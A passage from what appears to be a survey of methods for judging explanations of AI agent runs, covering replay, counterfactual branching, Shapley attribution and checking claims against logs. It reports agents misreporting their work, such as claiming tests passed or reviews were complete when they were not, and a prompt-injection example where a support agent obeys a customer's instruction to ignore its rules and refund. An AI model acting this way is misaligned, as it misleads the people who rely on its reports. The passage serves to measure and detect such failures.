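Explanations of the same run can also vary. *CatchBench* (2026) had models pick out a step in each of 126 recorded runs. When Claude Opus 5 did this twice, it named a different step in 9 of the runs, although its overall score was the same both times. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 6 runs.

Variation among explanations of the same run means something different from variation in behaviour. Suppose the researcher uses method A ten times to explain the tool call at step 5, each time from the same recorded context. If the agent attributes the call to the fare class six times and to the order of the tools four times, at least some of the answers are wrong or incomplete, because the call happened only once. If the agent gives these two explanations for two separate runs, both may be right.

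A study that collects one new run and one explanation each time cannot separate differences between runs from differences between explanations of the same run. It is better to record the runs first, have each method explain every run several times, and report how much the explanations of the same run differ. Users would find it hard to rely on a method whose explanations are good on average but change with every request.

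### Replay, re-execution and branching

Recording the runs is one of four ways to control the behaviour. Researchers use "replay" for several of them, but here it means only showing a recorded run again.

| Procedure | Question it can answer | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: show the recorded run unchanged | Which method explains this run better? | Variation in the explanations, and whether the run is typical |
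| Re-execution with stored tool results | How much do the agent's own choices vary? | Calls that have no stored result |
| Full re-execution: agent and tools start again | What does the agent usually do with this task? | Sampling, and any change in the tools or the model |
| Branching: restore one step, change something and continue | What difference does that change make from there on? | Sampling after the branch, and errors in restoring the state |

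Replay is the best basis for comparing A and B, since both explain the same events. But it cannot test a claim about causes, because nothing in the run changes.

With stored tool results, the agent makes its decisions afresh and receives the recorded response whenever it repeats a call. If it makes a call that the original run didn't, such as searching for flights on Wednesday, there is no stored response. Stopping and discarding all such runs would leave only those that resemble the original, which would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

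Full re-execution avoids this problem, and a test copy of the tools removes some of the variation. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs real business software this way, fixing the software versions and starting data and resetting everything before each run. The agent's own choices still vary. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) argues that rerunning a whole task is a poor test of a single change, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. Its method keeps the run up to one decision, edits what the model sees there, and compares only the next decision.

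Branching can also follow the consequences. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use it to score models that diagnose failed runs in a simulated online shop. The program repeats the recorded actions up to step $t$ and checks that every tool result matches the original exactly. It then carries out the diagnosing model's replacement action $a'$, and the original agent continues by itself five times. As a control, the program does the same with the agent's original action $a_t$. With $Y = 1$ for a successful continuation and 0 for a failure, the score is

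$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

In the airline run, the replacement at step 5 might be to look up the booking again. If the agent then succeeds four times out of five, but once out of five with its original action, the score is 0.6, or 60 points. The control matters because an agent sometimes recovers by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. With an agent that recovers 20% of the time anyway, five useless replacements would produce at least one success in 67% of cases, since

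$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Fixing a run by changing one step does not prove that the original mistake was at that step, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. In the airline run, the wrong note was written at step 3, but checking the booking again at step 5 would still fix the run.

A related problem arises when researchers branch without replacing anything and let the agent decide again. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that this also gives the agent a new chance at every later step. If the airline's agent starts again from step 1, it may write the correct note at step 3, and step 1 will appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. This rule found the right step in an artificial model with a known cause, but in a real run it could pick out a step where the agent only missed a chance to recover, such as step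 6, where the airline's agent might have noticed the pending fare check.

Restoring the state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. Restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

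Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed the error, and neither would checking the final results, which were the same throughout. The safest check is to restore a state, change nothing, and compare the resulting run with the original. With a closed model, an exact match may be impossible, so researchers have to show that the restored and original runs behave alike on average.

The change must also fit the state of the world. Before step 5, a researcher can correct the agent's note without causing a contradiction. After step 5, the booking has already moved to Thursday, so an agent with a corrected history would find a change that, according to that history, it never made.

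### Testing "it rebooked because of the fare rule"

Suppose a passenger with a Flex ticket writes that her meeting is now on Thursday. The agent reads a fare rule that allows free changes, finds a flight and rebooks her without asking. Method B produces the summary "It rebooked because of the fare rule." This summary matches the trace but may still give the wrong cause.

To test the claim, the researcher restores the state just before the rebooking and lets the agent continue ten times with the rule in its context and ten times without it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method for search agents, deleting one document from the results at one step and rerunning the agent from there. It attributes any later difference to the missing document, which is justified only if the continuation involves no randomness. If the agent's outputs are sampled, researchers need to run it repeatedly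 both with and without the document.

The result might look like this:

| | Rebooked | Did not rebook |
|---|---|---|
| With the fare rule | 7 | 3 |
| Without the fare rule | 4 | 6 |

The agent rebooked more often with the rule, but the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 11 rebookings as given and asks how often they would be split at least this unevenly if the rule made no difference. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 11 rebookings over 20 runs. In 25,200 of them, exactly seven fall in the group with the rule, in 5,400 eight do, in 450 nine and in 10 all ten. Doubling the sum to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

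$$p = 2 \times \frac{25{,}200 + 5{,}400 + 450 + 10}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37$$

A split this uneven would therefore occur in about 37% of such experiments even if the rule had no effect. The experiment is too small to support or refute the summary, since a 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect runs from about 12 percentage points fewer rebookings to 60 points more. With 50 runs in each group and the same percentages, $p$ would be below 0.01.

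Deleting the rule also shortens the context, which could itself change the agent's behavior, so it is better to replace the rule with one of similar length about something else, such as baggage. The researcher should decide beforehand what counts as a rebooking and how the passenger will respond if the agent asks her a question. Sampling only the agent's next action would take less compute, but it would miss runs in which the agent first asks for permission and then rebooks.

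### One run or many

If a much larger experiment confirmed the rates of 70% and 40%, it would show that the fare rule makes rebooking more likely. But the agent might still have rebooked this particular passenger without the rule.

The two rates limit how often the rule was decisive. Of 100 runs with the rule, 70 end in a rebooking, and 40 would have done so without it. The rule was therefore decisive in at least 30 of the 70, and in at most 60, because only 60 of the 100 runs would have ended without a rebooking without the rule. If a passenger's agent did rebook, the chance that the rule was decisive is between 43% and 86%, and more runs of the same kind will not narrow this range.

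Reusing the original random numbers may not show what would have happened in this run without the rule. Removing the rule changes the token probabilities, and the same random number can then select a different token merely because of the order in which the decoder lists the tokens. Two decoders that assign identical probabilities to each token could therefore produce different outputs from the same random numbers.

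The better kind of explanation depends on who is asking. A passenger who wants to dispute a fee needs to know what happened in her run, including the wrong note, however rare such notes are. An engineer deciding whether to rewrite the fare rule needs to know how it affects the agent's behaviour over many runs, and could be misled by one unusual case. Explanations of a single run can be firm about what happened and what the agent had read, but should usually give causes as probabilities.

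Before scoring two explanations, a judge has to settle whether each is about a single run or many. For example, the agent's own account might be "I rebooked you because changes are free", which is a claim about one run, while a trace summary might be "The agent tends to rebook when changes are free", which is a claim about many. If the judge tests both with the same 20 continuations, the results would test the summary directly but show only how plausible the agent's own account is.

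## Why the final result and single steps are not enough

A judge who knows which run an explanation is about still has to decide how much of that run to examine. The final result is the easiest to check, because a program can often do it. Checking single steps takes more work but is still far quicker than following the whole run. Either shortcut can miss the evidence that separates a good explanation from a bad one.

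### Right results with wrong explanations

The result of a run and the quality of its explanation can vary independently. In each of these four airline cases, a passenger wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday and then asks the agent why it used a particular rebooking tool.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | A Saver passenger pays the fee and gets her Thursday flight. The agent replies that it used the Saver tool because its note said "Saver", which is true. | A Flex passenger gets her Thursday flight for free. The agent replies that it used the Flex tool because her ticket is Flex. In fact it used the first tool on its list. |
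| Wrong result | A Saver passenger's change is stuck at the fare check. The agent replies that it used the Flex tool because its note said "Flex", which is true. | A Saver passenger's change is stuck at the fare check. The agent gives the same reply about its note, but in fact it used the first tool on its list. |

To compare explanations, we have to tell the columns of this table apart, but we can only tell the rows apart from the final result. In the bottom row, even the wording of the explanation is the same in both columns.

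The airline is most likely to overlook the case at the top right, because the passenger has her flight and the explanation sounds correct. Nobody has a reason to look further until a Saver passenger gets the Flex tool too. In the case at the bottom left, the passenger has no confirmed flight, but the engineers get an accurate account of what to fix.

If the agent's own account (method A) and the trace summary (method B) explain the same recorded runs, scoring them by the results of those runs will always produce a tie. If they explain different runs, the method whose runs were more successful will score higher, regardless of how good its explanations are.

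### What judges miss when they see only the outcome

A run can also end well even though the agent skipped something important. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested whether model judges notice such omissions at a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The desk's written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm that the item is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, and tell the customer only what the records support.

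A fixed script produced correct runs, and a program turned them into 300 faulty ones by changing one thing in each. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply word for word the same. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility sends the customer the same message as one that checks.

One judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For each faulty run of these four types, that input was identical to the input for the correct run, so the judge could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, along with 33 of 100 correct runs. These rates don't show partial success, because the judge flagged replies for reasons unrelated to the faults.

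Mohammadi therefore paired each faulty run $\tau_i$ with the correct run $\tau_i^0$ it came from. If $J$ is 1 when the judge flags a run and 0 when it does not, the paired score over $n$ pairs is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_i^0)\right]$$

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags faulty and correct runs at the same rate, however high that rate is.

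| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only request and reply | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, sees and checks every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 8B model, sees and checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B model flagged nearly everything, yet it would rank as the best judge on the first column alone. In the top row, the paired score is lower than the difference between the two percentages because many of the faulty runs came from cases whose correct version the judge also tended to flag.

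The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. In a later experiment, the 14B model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, its paired score was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. But when it checked each step, it paid too little attention to the reply. It caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 had the same wording. It accepted a reply saying that a subscription had been cancelled, although no record mentioned a subscription.

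Mohammadi chose the mix of faults, so the experiment does not show how common invisible faults are in practice. When the 14B model ran the support desk 60 times, a rule-based check found problems in 13 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which changes the reply. But any judge given the same information, even a far more capable model, would also score zero on unchanged replies unless it could look up the records itself.

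The same pairing would work for explanations. Suppose the agent checks the fare rules for one Flex passenger and skips the check for another, and both get the right booking and the same email. If the agent reports in both summaries that it confirmed the rules, the first summary is true and the second is false. A judge who sees only the booking and the summary has to give both summaries the same rating.

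### Several routes to the same wrong answer

A wrong result is also hard to interpret, because different mistakes can produce it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) distinguished three such mistakes using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. For each of 158 multiple-choice questions, agents had to set up a simulation, run it and use its output to choose an answer.

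The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations. For each question with a numerical answer, they checked, without a human or model judge, whether the agent had computed the right value, whether it had then seen that value in a tool result, and whether it had answered with it.

One study compared pasting the simulator's report into the agent's context with saving it to a file and giving the agent a table of contents.

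| | GPT-5.2, pasted | GPT-5.2, file | GPT-5.4, pasted | GPT-5.4, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and used it. For GPT-5.2, with the pasted report first and the file second, the products are

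$$0.650 \times 0.966 \times 0.953 \approx 0.60 \qquad 0.625 \times 0.907 \times 0.824 \approx 0.47$$

Most of the fall comes from the last factor. The agents often asked the simulator for a second file with more digits and read that file instead of the report. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750, one of the wrong options. Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. When the researchers told the agents which file to trust, the agents answered correctly about 99% of the time once they had seen the right value.

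Someone who knew only that the answer was wrong might accept the agent's explanation "I set up the simulation incorrectly", even though the simulation was fine and the agent had misused its output. Final scores also failed to show a problem with GPT-5.4. When the report came as a file, GPT-5.4 never opened it in 42% of runs, but it also computed the right value more often, so its accuracy was about the same with both kinds of delivery.

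In the airline run, the lookup at step 2 returned the fare class "Saver". The agent saw the right value but did not act on it, so an explanation that blames missing information would be wrong. This check is harder to do on a live booking system, because its results change.

Longer runs give more opportunities for this kind of error. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out that a final score hides abandoned strategies, corrections, recoveries, unexpected behaviour and attempts to game the test. Their software, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, uses a model judge to label the agent's activities and puts them on a timeline. They tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper with the help of sub-agents.

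The judge labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs "hypothesising". Writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens that the software assigned to activities, while working out solutions used only about 22,000. A grade for the finished paper would not show this, and a reader of the paper might well believe an explanation that the agent had explored many ideas first. But each output got only one label, so the judge may have missed hypotheses in outputs that were mainly about something else.

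### From a small error to a late failure

Judging each step separately would catch some of what the final result conceals, but a step can look fine and still pass on an earlier mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that misperceives something at step $t$. The error limits its reasoning at step $t+2$, influences its choice of tool at $t+4$ and causes a visible failure at $t+7$. A longer version of the airline run, with ten steps, could go like this:

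| Step | What happens | Reasonable, given the step's immediate context? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ($t$) | The agent notes the fare class as "Flex" | No, the record says "Saver" |
| 5 ($t+2$) | It decides that it need not mention a fee | Yes, given the note |
| 7 ($t+4$) | It calls the Flex rebooking tool | Yes, given the note |
| 10 ($t+7$) | It checks the booking and finds that the airline has cancelled the change | Yes, checking is sensible |

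If the other steps are also fine, nine out of ten pass and the run scores 90%, although the passenger has lost her seat. An accurate explanation of step 7 alone would still not reveal the mistake at step 3.

An agent may also decide on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. In an example from Shah, a customer's message to a support agent includes an instruction to ignore the agent's rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. A developer who blamed the tool call would miss the decision, which came one step earlier.

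Errors left by earlier work can cause a large share of an agent's later failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each attempt started from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5% when it started from the version left by earlier attempts. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures.

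Explanations of an agent's separate components are hard to combine. The explanation might be a map of important pixels for one component, weights for words for another, and a log of actions for a third. Zhu and colleagues point out that these have no common scale, so they do not show whether the agent failed because it looked at the wrong thing or chose the wrong tool.

### Dividing the blame among components

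A common scale would give each component a share of the result. SHAP, one of the methods for single predictions, takes its shares from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. For component $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ components, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

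Here $v(S)$ is the system's performance with only the components in $S$. The formula averages the change in performance from adding component $i$ over all the orders in which the components could be added.

Zhu and colleagues object that this requires a meaningful $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ combinations of components. An agent without perception has nothing to reason about, and an agent without tools cannot carry out its plan, so most combinations are undefined or certain to fail. They also argue that an agent's components work together too closely to split the result into separate contributions.

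Suppose an agent consists of perception, planning, reasoning and tool execution, and succeeds only if it has all four. Then $v(N) = 1$ and every smaller combination scores 0. A component adds something only when it joins last, after the other three, so its value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{3!\,0!}{4!}\,(1 - 0) = \frac{6}{24} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Every component receives a share of 1/4 because a working agent needs all of them, so the shares do not show which one was faulty in a failed run. Calculating the shares for the failed run does not help, because one faulty component makes the complete agent score 0, and every component's share is then also 0.

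This is a good argument against removing components, but researchers can replace them instead. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied agents with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module ran either on a small Llama 3 model, as a baseline, or on the model they were testing. All $2^4 = 16$ combinations were complete agents, so the researchers could measure each one's success rate.

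The same idea can locate a fault. Suppose the airline has a reliable substitute for each of the four components. Let $v(S)$ now be 1 if the run fails with the agent's own components in $S$ and substitutes for the rest, and 0 if it succeeds. If only planning is faulty, the run fails exactly when $S$ includes planning. Planning then gets a value of 1 and the other three get 0.

Even removing an agent's components can sometimes show how much each one contributes. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For a small Llama model answering questions that required combining several facts, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Planning had a value of −0.029, so on average it made the agent slightly worse. Agents without tools did very badly, but they still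 produced scores. These components were optional additions to a language model, so the result does not refute Zhu and colleagues' argument about parts that an agent cannot do without.

Values for modules are averages over many tasks. To explain one failure, Shah applies the formula to the steps of a single run, keeping some of the agent's original actions and letting it decide the others again. This can reveal errors that cause a failure only in combination. In the airline run, the wrong note at step 3 might have done no harm if the agent had reacted to the pending fare check at step 6. Testing each error with the other kept in place makes both look fully responsible, so their shares add up to about 2, while testing each after the agent has redone the other step makes both look irrelevant. The Shapley value splits the responsibility between them. In an artificial test with two such errors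 and one irrelevant step, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0, which add up to close to the correct total of 0.91.

However, equal shares don't show whether an engineer has to fix one error or both. The formula also gives the wrong note and the order of the tools 1/2 each if either alone would have caused the wrong call. The airline would then have to fix both, whereas fixing one is enough when both errors were necessary. An explanation should therefore state how the causes combine as well as how important each one is.

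The method also takes a lot of computation. The eight steps of the airline run have $2^8 = 256$ combinations, so running each ten times would take 2,560 continuations to explain one failure. Shah's program samples combinations instead of running them all, which adds uncertainty. It also needs test copies of the tools, because continuations that used the real ones could change a passenger's actual booking.

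### Warning signs in fifty airline runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution scores with a direct review of execution traces. An agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline. GPT-5 read each trace without knowing whether the run had succeeded and flagged problems in six categories: fit with the user's request, adherence to the plan, correct tool calls, tool choice, tracking the task's state, and recovery from errors.

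The category most closely linked to failure was state tracking, which covers mistakes like the false "Flex" note. GPT-5 flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Readers can reconstruct the counts from these percentages and the success rates in the paper.

| State-tracking problem | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 6 | 16 | 37.5% |
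| Not flagged | 9 | 25 | 34 | 73.5% |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 | 62.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, such problems reduce the probability of success by 49%. This is the relative fall from 73.5% to 37.5%, and the absolute fall is 36 percentage points.

The reconstructed table has 19 failures, but another table in the paper lists 22. Fisher's exact test, summing the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed one, gives a $p$-value of about 0.027 for the reconstructed counts. That value rises to about 0.13 if the three extra failures belong among the unflagged runs, and falls below 0.001 if they belong among the flagged runs. The researchers also tested six categories on the same 50 runs, which makes it more likely that at least one would look important by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the original 0.027 by six, giving about 0.16.

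Poor state tracking is therefore a plausible warning sign, but it needs testing on more runs. The study doesn't show that poor tracking caused the failures, since harder tasks could cause both. Incorrect tool calls were flagged more often in successful runs (14 of 31) than in failed ones (6 of 19). That difference could easily be due to chance, but the successful runs with flagged calls show that agents can recover from a bad step. Counting bad steps is therefore not enough to judge a whole run.

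A second set of runs, in which GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web tasks from AssistantBench, adds little evidence because only two runs succeeded. The paper treats wrong tool choice as a decisive error in these runs because it appeared in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But if 15 of the 33 runs had been flagged for this error at random, there would still be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

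The test of attribution was also indirect. The researchers reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked fit with the request first, followed by state tracking and correct tool calls. It could not have identified a faulty step, because the data no longer contained any steps. The experiment supports only the claim that importance scores for a collection of runs do not explain one failed run. It does not show that attribution over steps would fail. It also does not show that GPT-5 found the right fault in each trace, since nobody checked its flags against known faults.

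### Labelling the true cause

To check whether a method finds the right part of a run, researchers need runs in which the cause of an action is already known. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,351 such runs, built from three existing sets of agent tests. Each run has a target action, which can be a useful action, an unsafe one or a refusal. A label names the earlier part of the run that was the main cause of that action, such as the user's request, a stored memory or the result of a tool call.

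A language model helped write these labels. A program checked that each cause came before its target, a model reviewed whether the label made sense, and labels that failed went back for repair. The paper also mentions human review, but its description of the validation procedure covers only the automatic checks. The procedure does not include changing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to such labels in general because a log does not show causes.

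The researchers tried two simple methods, both based on how probable a language model considers the target action $y$. The incremental method reveals the run one part at a time and scores part $c_i$ by how much it raises the probability:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

Leave-one-out starts with the complete record before the target, removes one part at a time, and scores each part by how much the target's probability falls without it. The table shows how often each method gave its top score to the labelled cause.

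| Target action | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Useful action | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

In 511 of the 1,349 scored runs, the labelled cause came immediately before the target. A rule that always blamed the preceding part would be right 38% of the time, slightly more often than the incremental method. Leave-one-out found 92% of these nearby causes, but only 30% of causes further back.

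It did worst on useful actions with a distant cause, finding only 12%, possibly because later parts of a run often repeat the user's request, so removing the original barely changes the probability.

Researchers can get more reliable labels by inserting the error themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark with 12,326 labels from runs in which researchers repeated the beginning of an earlier run and then inserted one error. The researchers know which step they changed, but inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

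### The cost of judging whole runs

Following a run in full avoids many of these problems but takes a lot of work. The research run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed produced almost 13 million tokens. One person would need roughly 650 hours to read it, assuming about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute. Few people have the expertise to judge such a run, and they do not have more time when agents produce more text.

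Model judges read faster than people, but the results depend on the choice of judge, its instructions and the size of the pieces it labels. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the 580 outputs five times, which takes 2,900 judgments for one set of labels. For research activities, all five labels agreed for 474 outputs, or 82%. The judge was fairly consistent, but a judge that tends to overlook hypotheses may overlook the same one five times. Pilditch and colleagues therefore recommend checking the labels against those of human experts.

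A compromise that takes less work is to check every step the explanation cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample is necessary because if the explanation leaves out the decisive step, the judge has no reason to check that step.

Even a judge who reads everything may find more than one valid explanation. Chen and colleagues concede this for some runs in their benchmark. In one run, a user builds up a pretext over several messages and then makes a request that leads the agent to access login credentials. The labeled main cause is the final request, but the pretext would also be a reasonable choice.

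In the original airline run, three explanations may all be true: the agent wrote a false note at step 3, failed to compare the note with the record before step 5, and ignored the pending fare check at step 6. If the answer key contains only the first, a judge will mark the third as wrong even if it is correct. Researchers should list the acceptable explanations before they see any from A or B, and match them to the question. An engineer who asks where the error began needs to hear about step 3, while a passenger who asks why the agent told her the change was complete needs to hear about step 6.

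## Scoring an explanation against the execution trace

Once researchers have decided which runs and which parts of them to judge, the most direct way to test an explanation is to compare each claim with the log. This measures trace-faithfulness and requires neither the model's activations nor new runs. It is also useful outside research. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of the problems developers object to, even though those problems have become less common overall.

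### From sentences to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Match each claim to the logged action or result that it describes.
3. Mark the claims that the log contradicts or fails to support.
4. List the consequential actions that the explanation leaves out.

Suppose the passenger in the original airline run asks what happened, and the agent gives its own account (method A): "I looked up your booking and found a flight on Thursday. I confirmed that your ticket allows free changes, so I used the free rebooking tool. The change is complete, and I've emailed your new itinerary."

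| Claim | What the log shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| It looked up the booking | Step 2 | Supported |
| It found a flight on Thursday | Step 4 | Supported |
| It confirmed that the ticket allows free changes | No such check, and step 2 returned "Saver" | Contradicted |
| It used the free rebooking tool | Step 5 | Supported |
| It did so because changes are free | The call, but not the reason for it | Undecided |
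| The change is complete | Step 6 returned "awaiting fare check" | Contradicted |
| It emailed the itinerary | Step 7 | Supported |

The log supports four of the six claims that can be checked against it, or 67%. In the last step of the procedure, the judge would list the false note from step 3 and the pending fare check from step 6. The account also omits the request for a booking reference at step 1, but this omission does not harm the passenger.

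The percentage depends on how the judge splits the sentences. If "emailed your new itinerary" became two claims, one about sending an email and one about its contents, the score would rise to five out of seven. An agent could also raise its score by adding trivial true statements. It is better to report the number of false claims as well as the percentage, and to have the same person or program split the explanations from both methods.

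Different kinds of claim need different evidence. "I didn't charge your card" is true only if no charge appears in the log. "The change is complete" describes an outcome, so the judge has to look for the action that verified it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that builds a graph linking each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. A program copies the records at the bottom of the graph, and a language model groups them and adds the links. A reviewer can therefore rely on the records but should check the links.

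### How much agents' reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. They looked at the plan $P$ that an agent stated, the log $L$ of its tool calls, and its final report $R$. To make these comparable, they reduced every planned step, tool call and claim to one of six types, such as reading, writing or running a command. Their three main measures are

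$$\text{Divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions in } L \text{ that a claim in } R \text{ matches}}{|L|}$$

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

LCS stands for longest common subsequence, the largest number of steps that two records share in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

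Suppose the airline's agent had announced a plan to look up the booking, search for flights, check the fee, rebook and send an email. It did everything except check the fee, so divergence is $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$. In its account, the agent mentions four of the eight logged steps, so omission is 0.5. It also claims to have done all five planned steps, including the fee check it skipped, so repair is $5/5 - 4/5 = 0.2$.

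In the real sessions, the average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the session. "I updated the test files" might truthfully describe ten edits and still count as one. The researchers call their omission figure conservative because their model judge was too generous in matching claims to actions, which lowers the figure, but the rule of one action per claim raises it.

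They also had a model reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. The average F1 score was 0.20, and the median was 0.14. This too is largely a matter of length. A reconstruction that listed four actions for a 59-action log, all of them correct, would score only

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13$$

Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that covers little of the log is a very weak sign that something went wrong.

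Divergence averaged 0.36 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The median repair score was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions, which means that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plan rather than the log.

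Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair cannot be above zero. A log with few kinds of action will also tend to match both the plan and the report badly, which raises both scores. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, and the estimate barely changed, but controlling for length does not remove the overlap between the formulas. Pairing each report with the plan and log of another session would show how much of the correlation remains. Without such a test, the drift is plausible but its size is uncertain.

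One report stated "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log showed the agent inspecting an earlier test run and reading files. Claims about outcomes, such as whether tests passed or a pull request was created, made up 32% of all claims. These outcomes are often what a developer most wants to know, but a log of tool calls may not confirm them directly.

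### When an omission is a fault

A summary has to leave things out, and a report that covered all 59 actions would be about as long as the log. An omission is a fault if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next, or if the reader had asked for it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions of the second kind. Agents based on 12 models reviewed collections of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service, and had to report what they had covered. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and they counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

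| Coverage and what the agent reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of the 1,140 runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, so these rates don't apply to agents in general. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was incomplete, so the honesty of a report and the quality of the work need separate scores.

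For omissions that the user did not ask about, a researcher can weight actions by their consequences. If $w_a$ is the weight of action $a$, then

$$\text{Weighted omission} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a \text{ mentioned}} w_a}{\sum_{a \in L} w_a}$$

In the airline run, the false note (step 3), the wrong tool call (step 5) and the pending fare check (step 6) could each make the passenger lose money or her seat. Suppose these three steps have a weight of 5 each and the other five have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 20. Method A's account mentions steps 2, 4, 5 and 7, which have a combined weight of 8. The trace summary (method B) might be: "The agent recorded the fare as Flex at step 3 and called the Flex rebooking tool at step 5. At step 6, the change was still awaiting a fare check." The three steps it mentions have a combined weight of 15.

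| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, all steps equal | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Omission, weighted by consequence | 0.60 | 0.25 |

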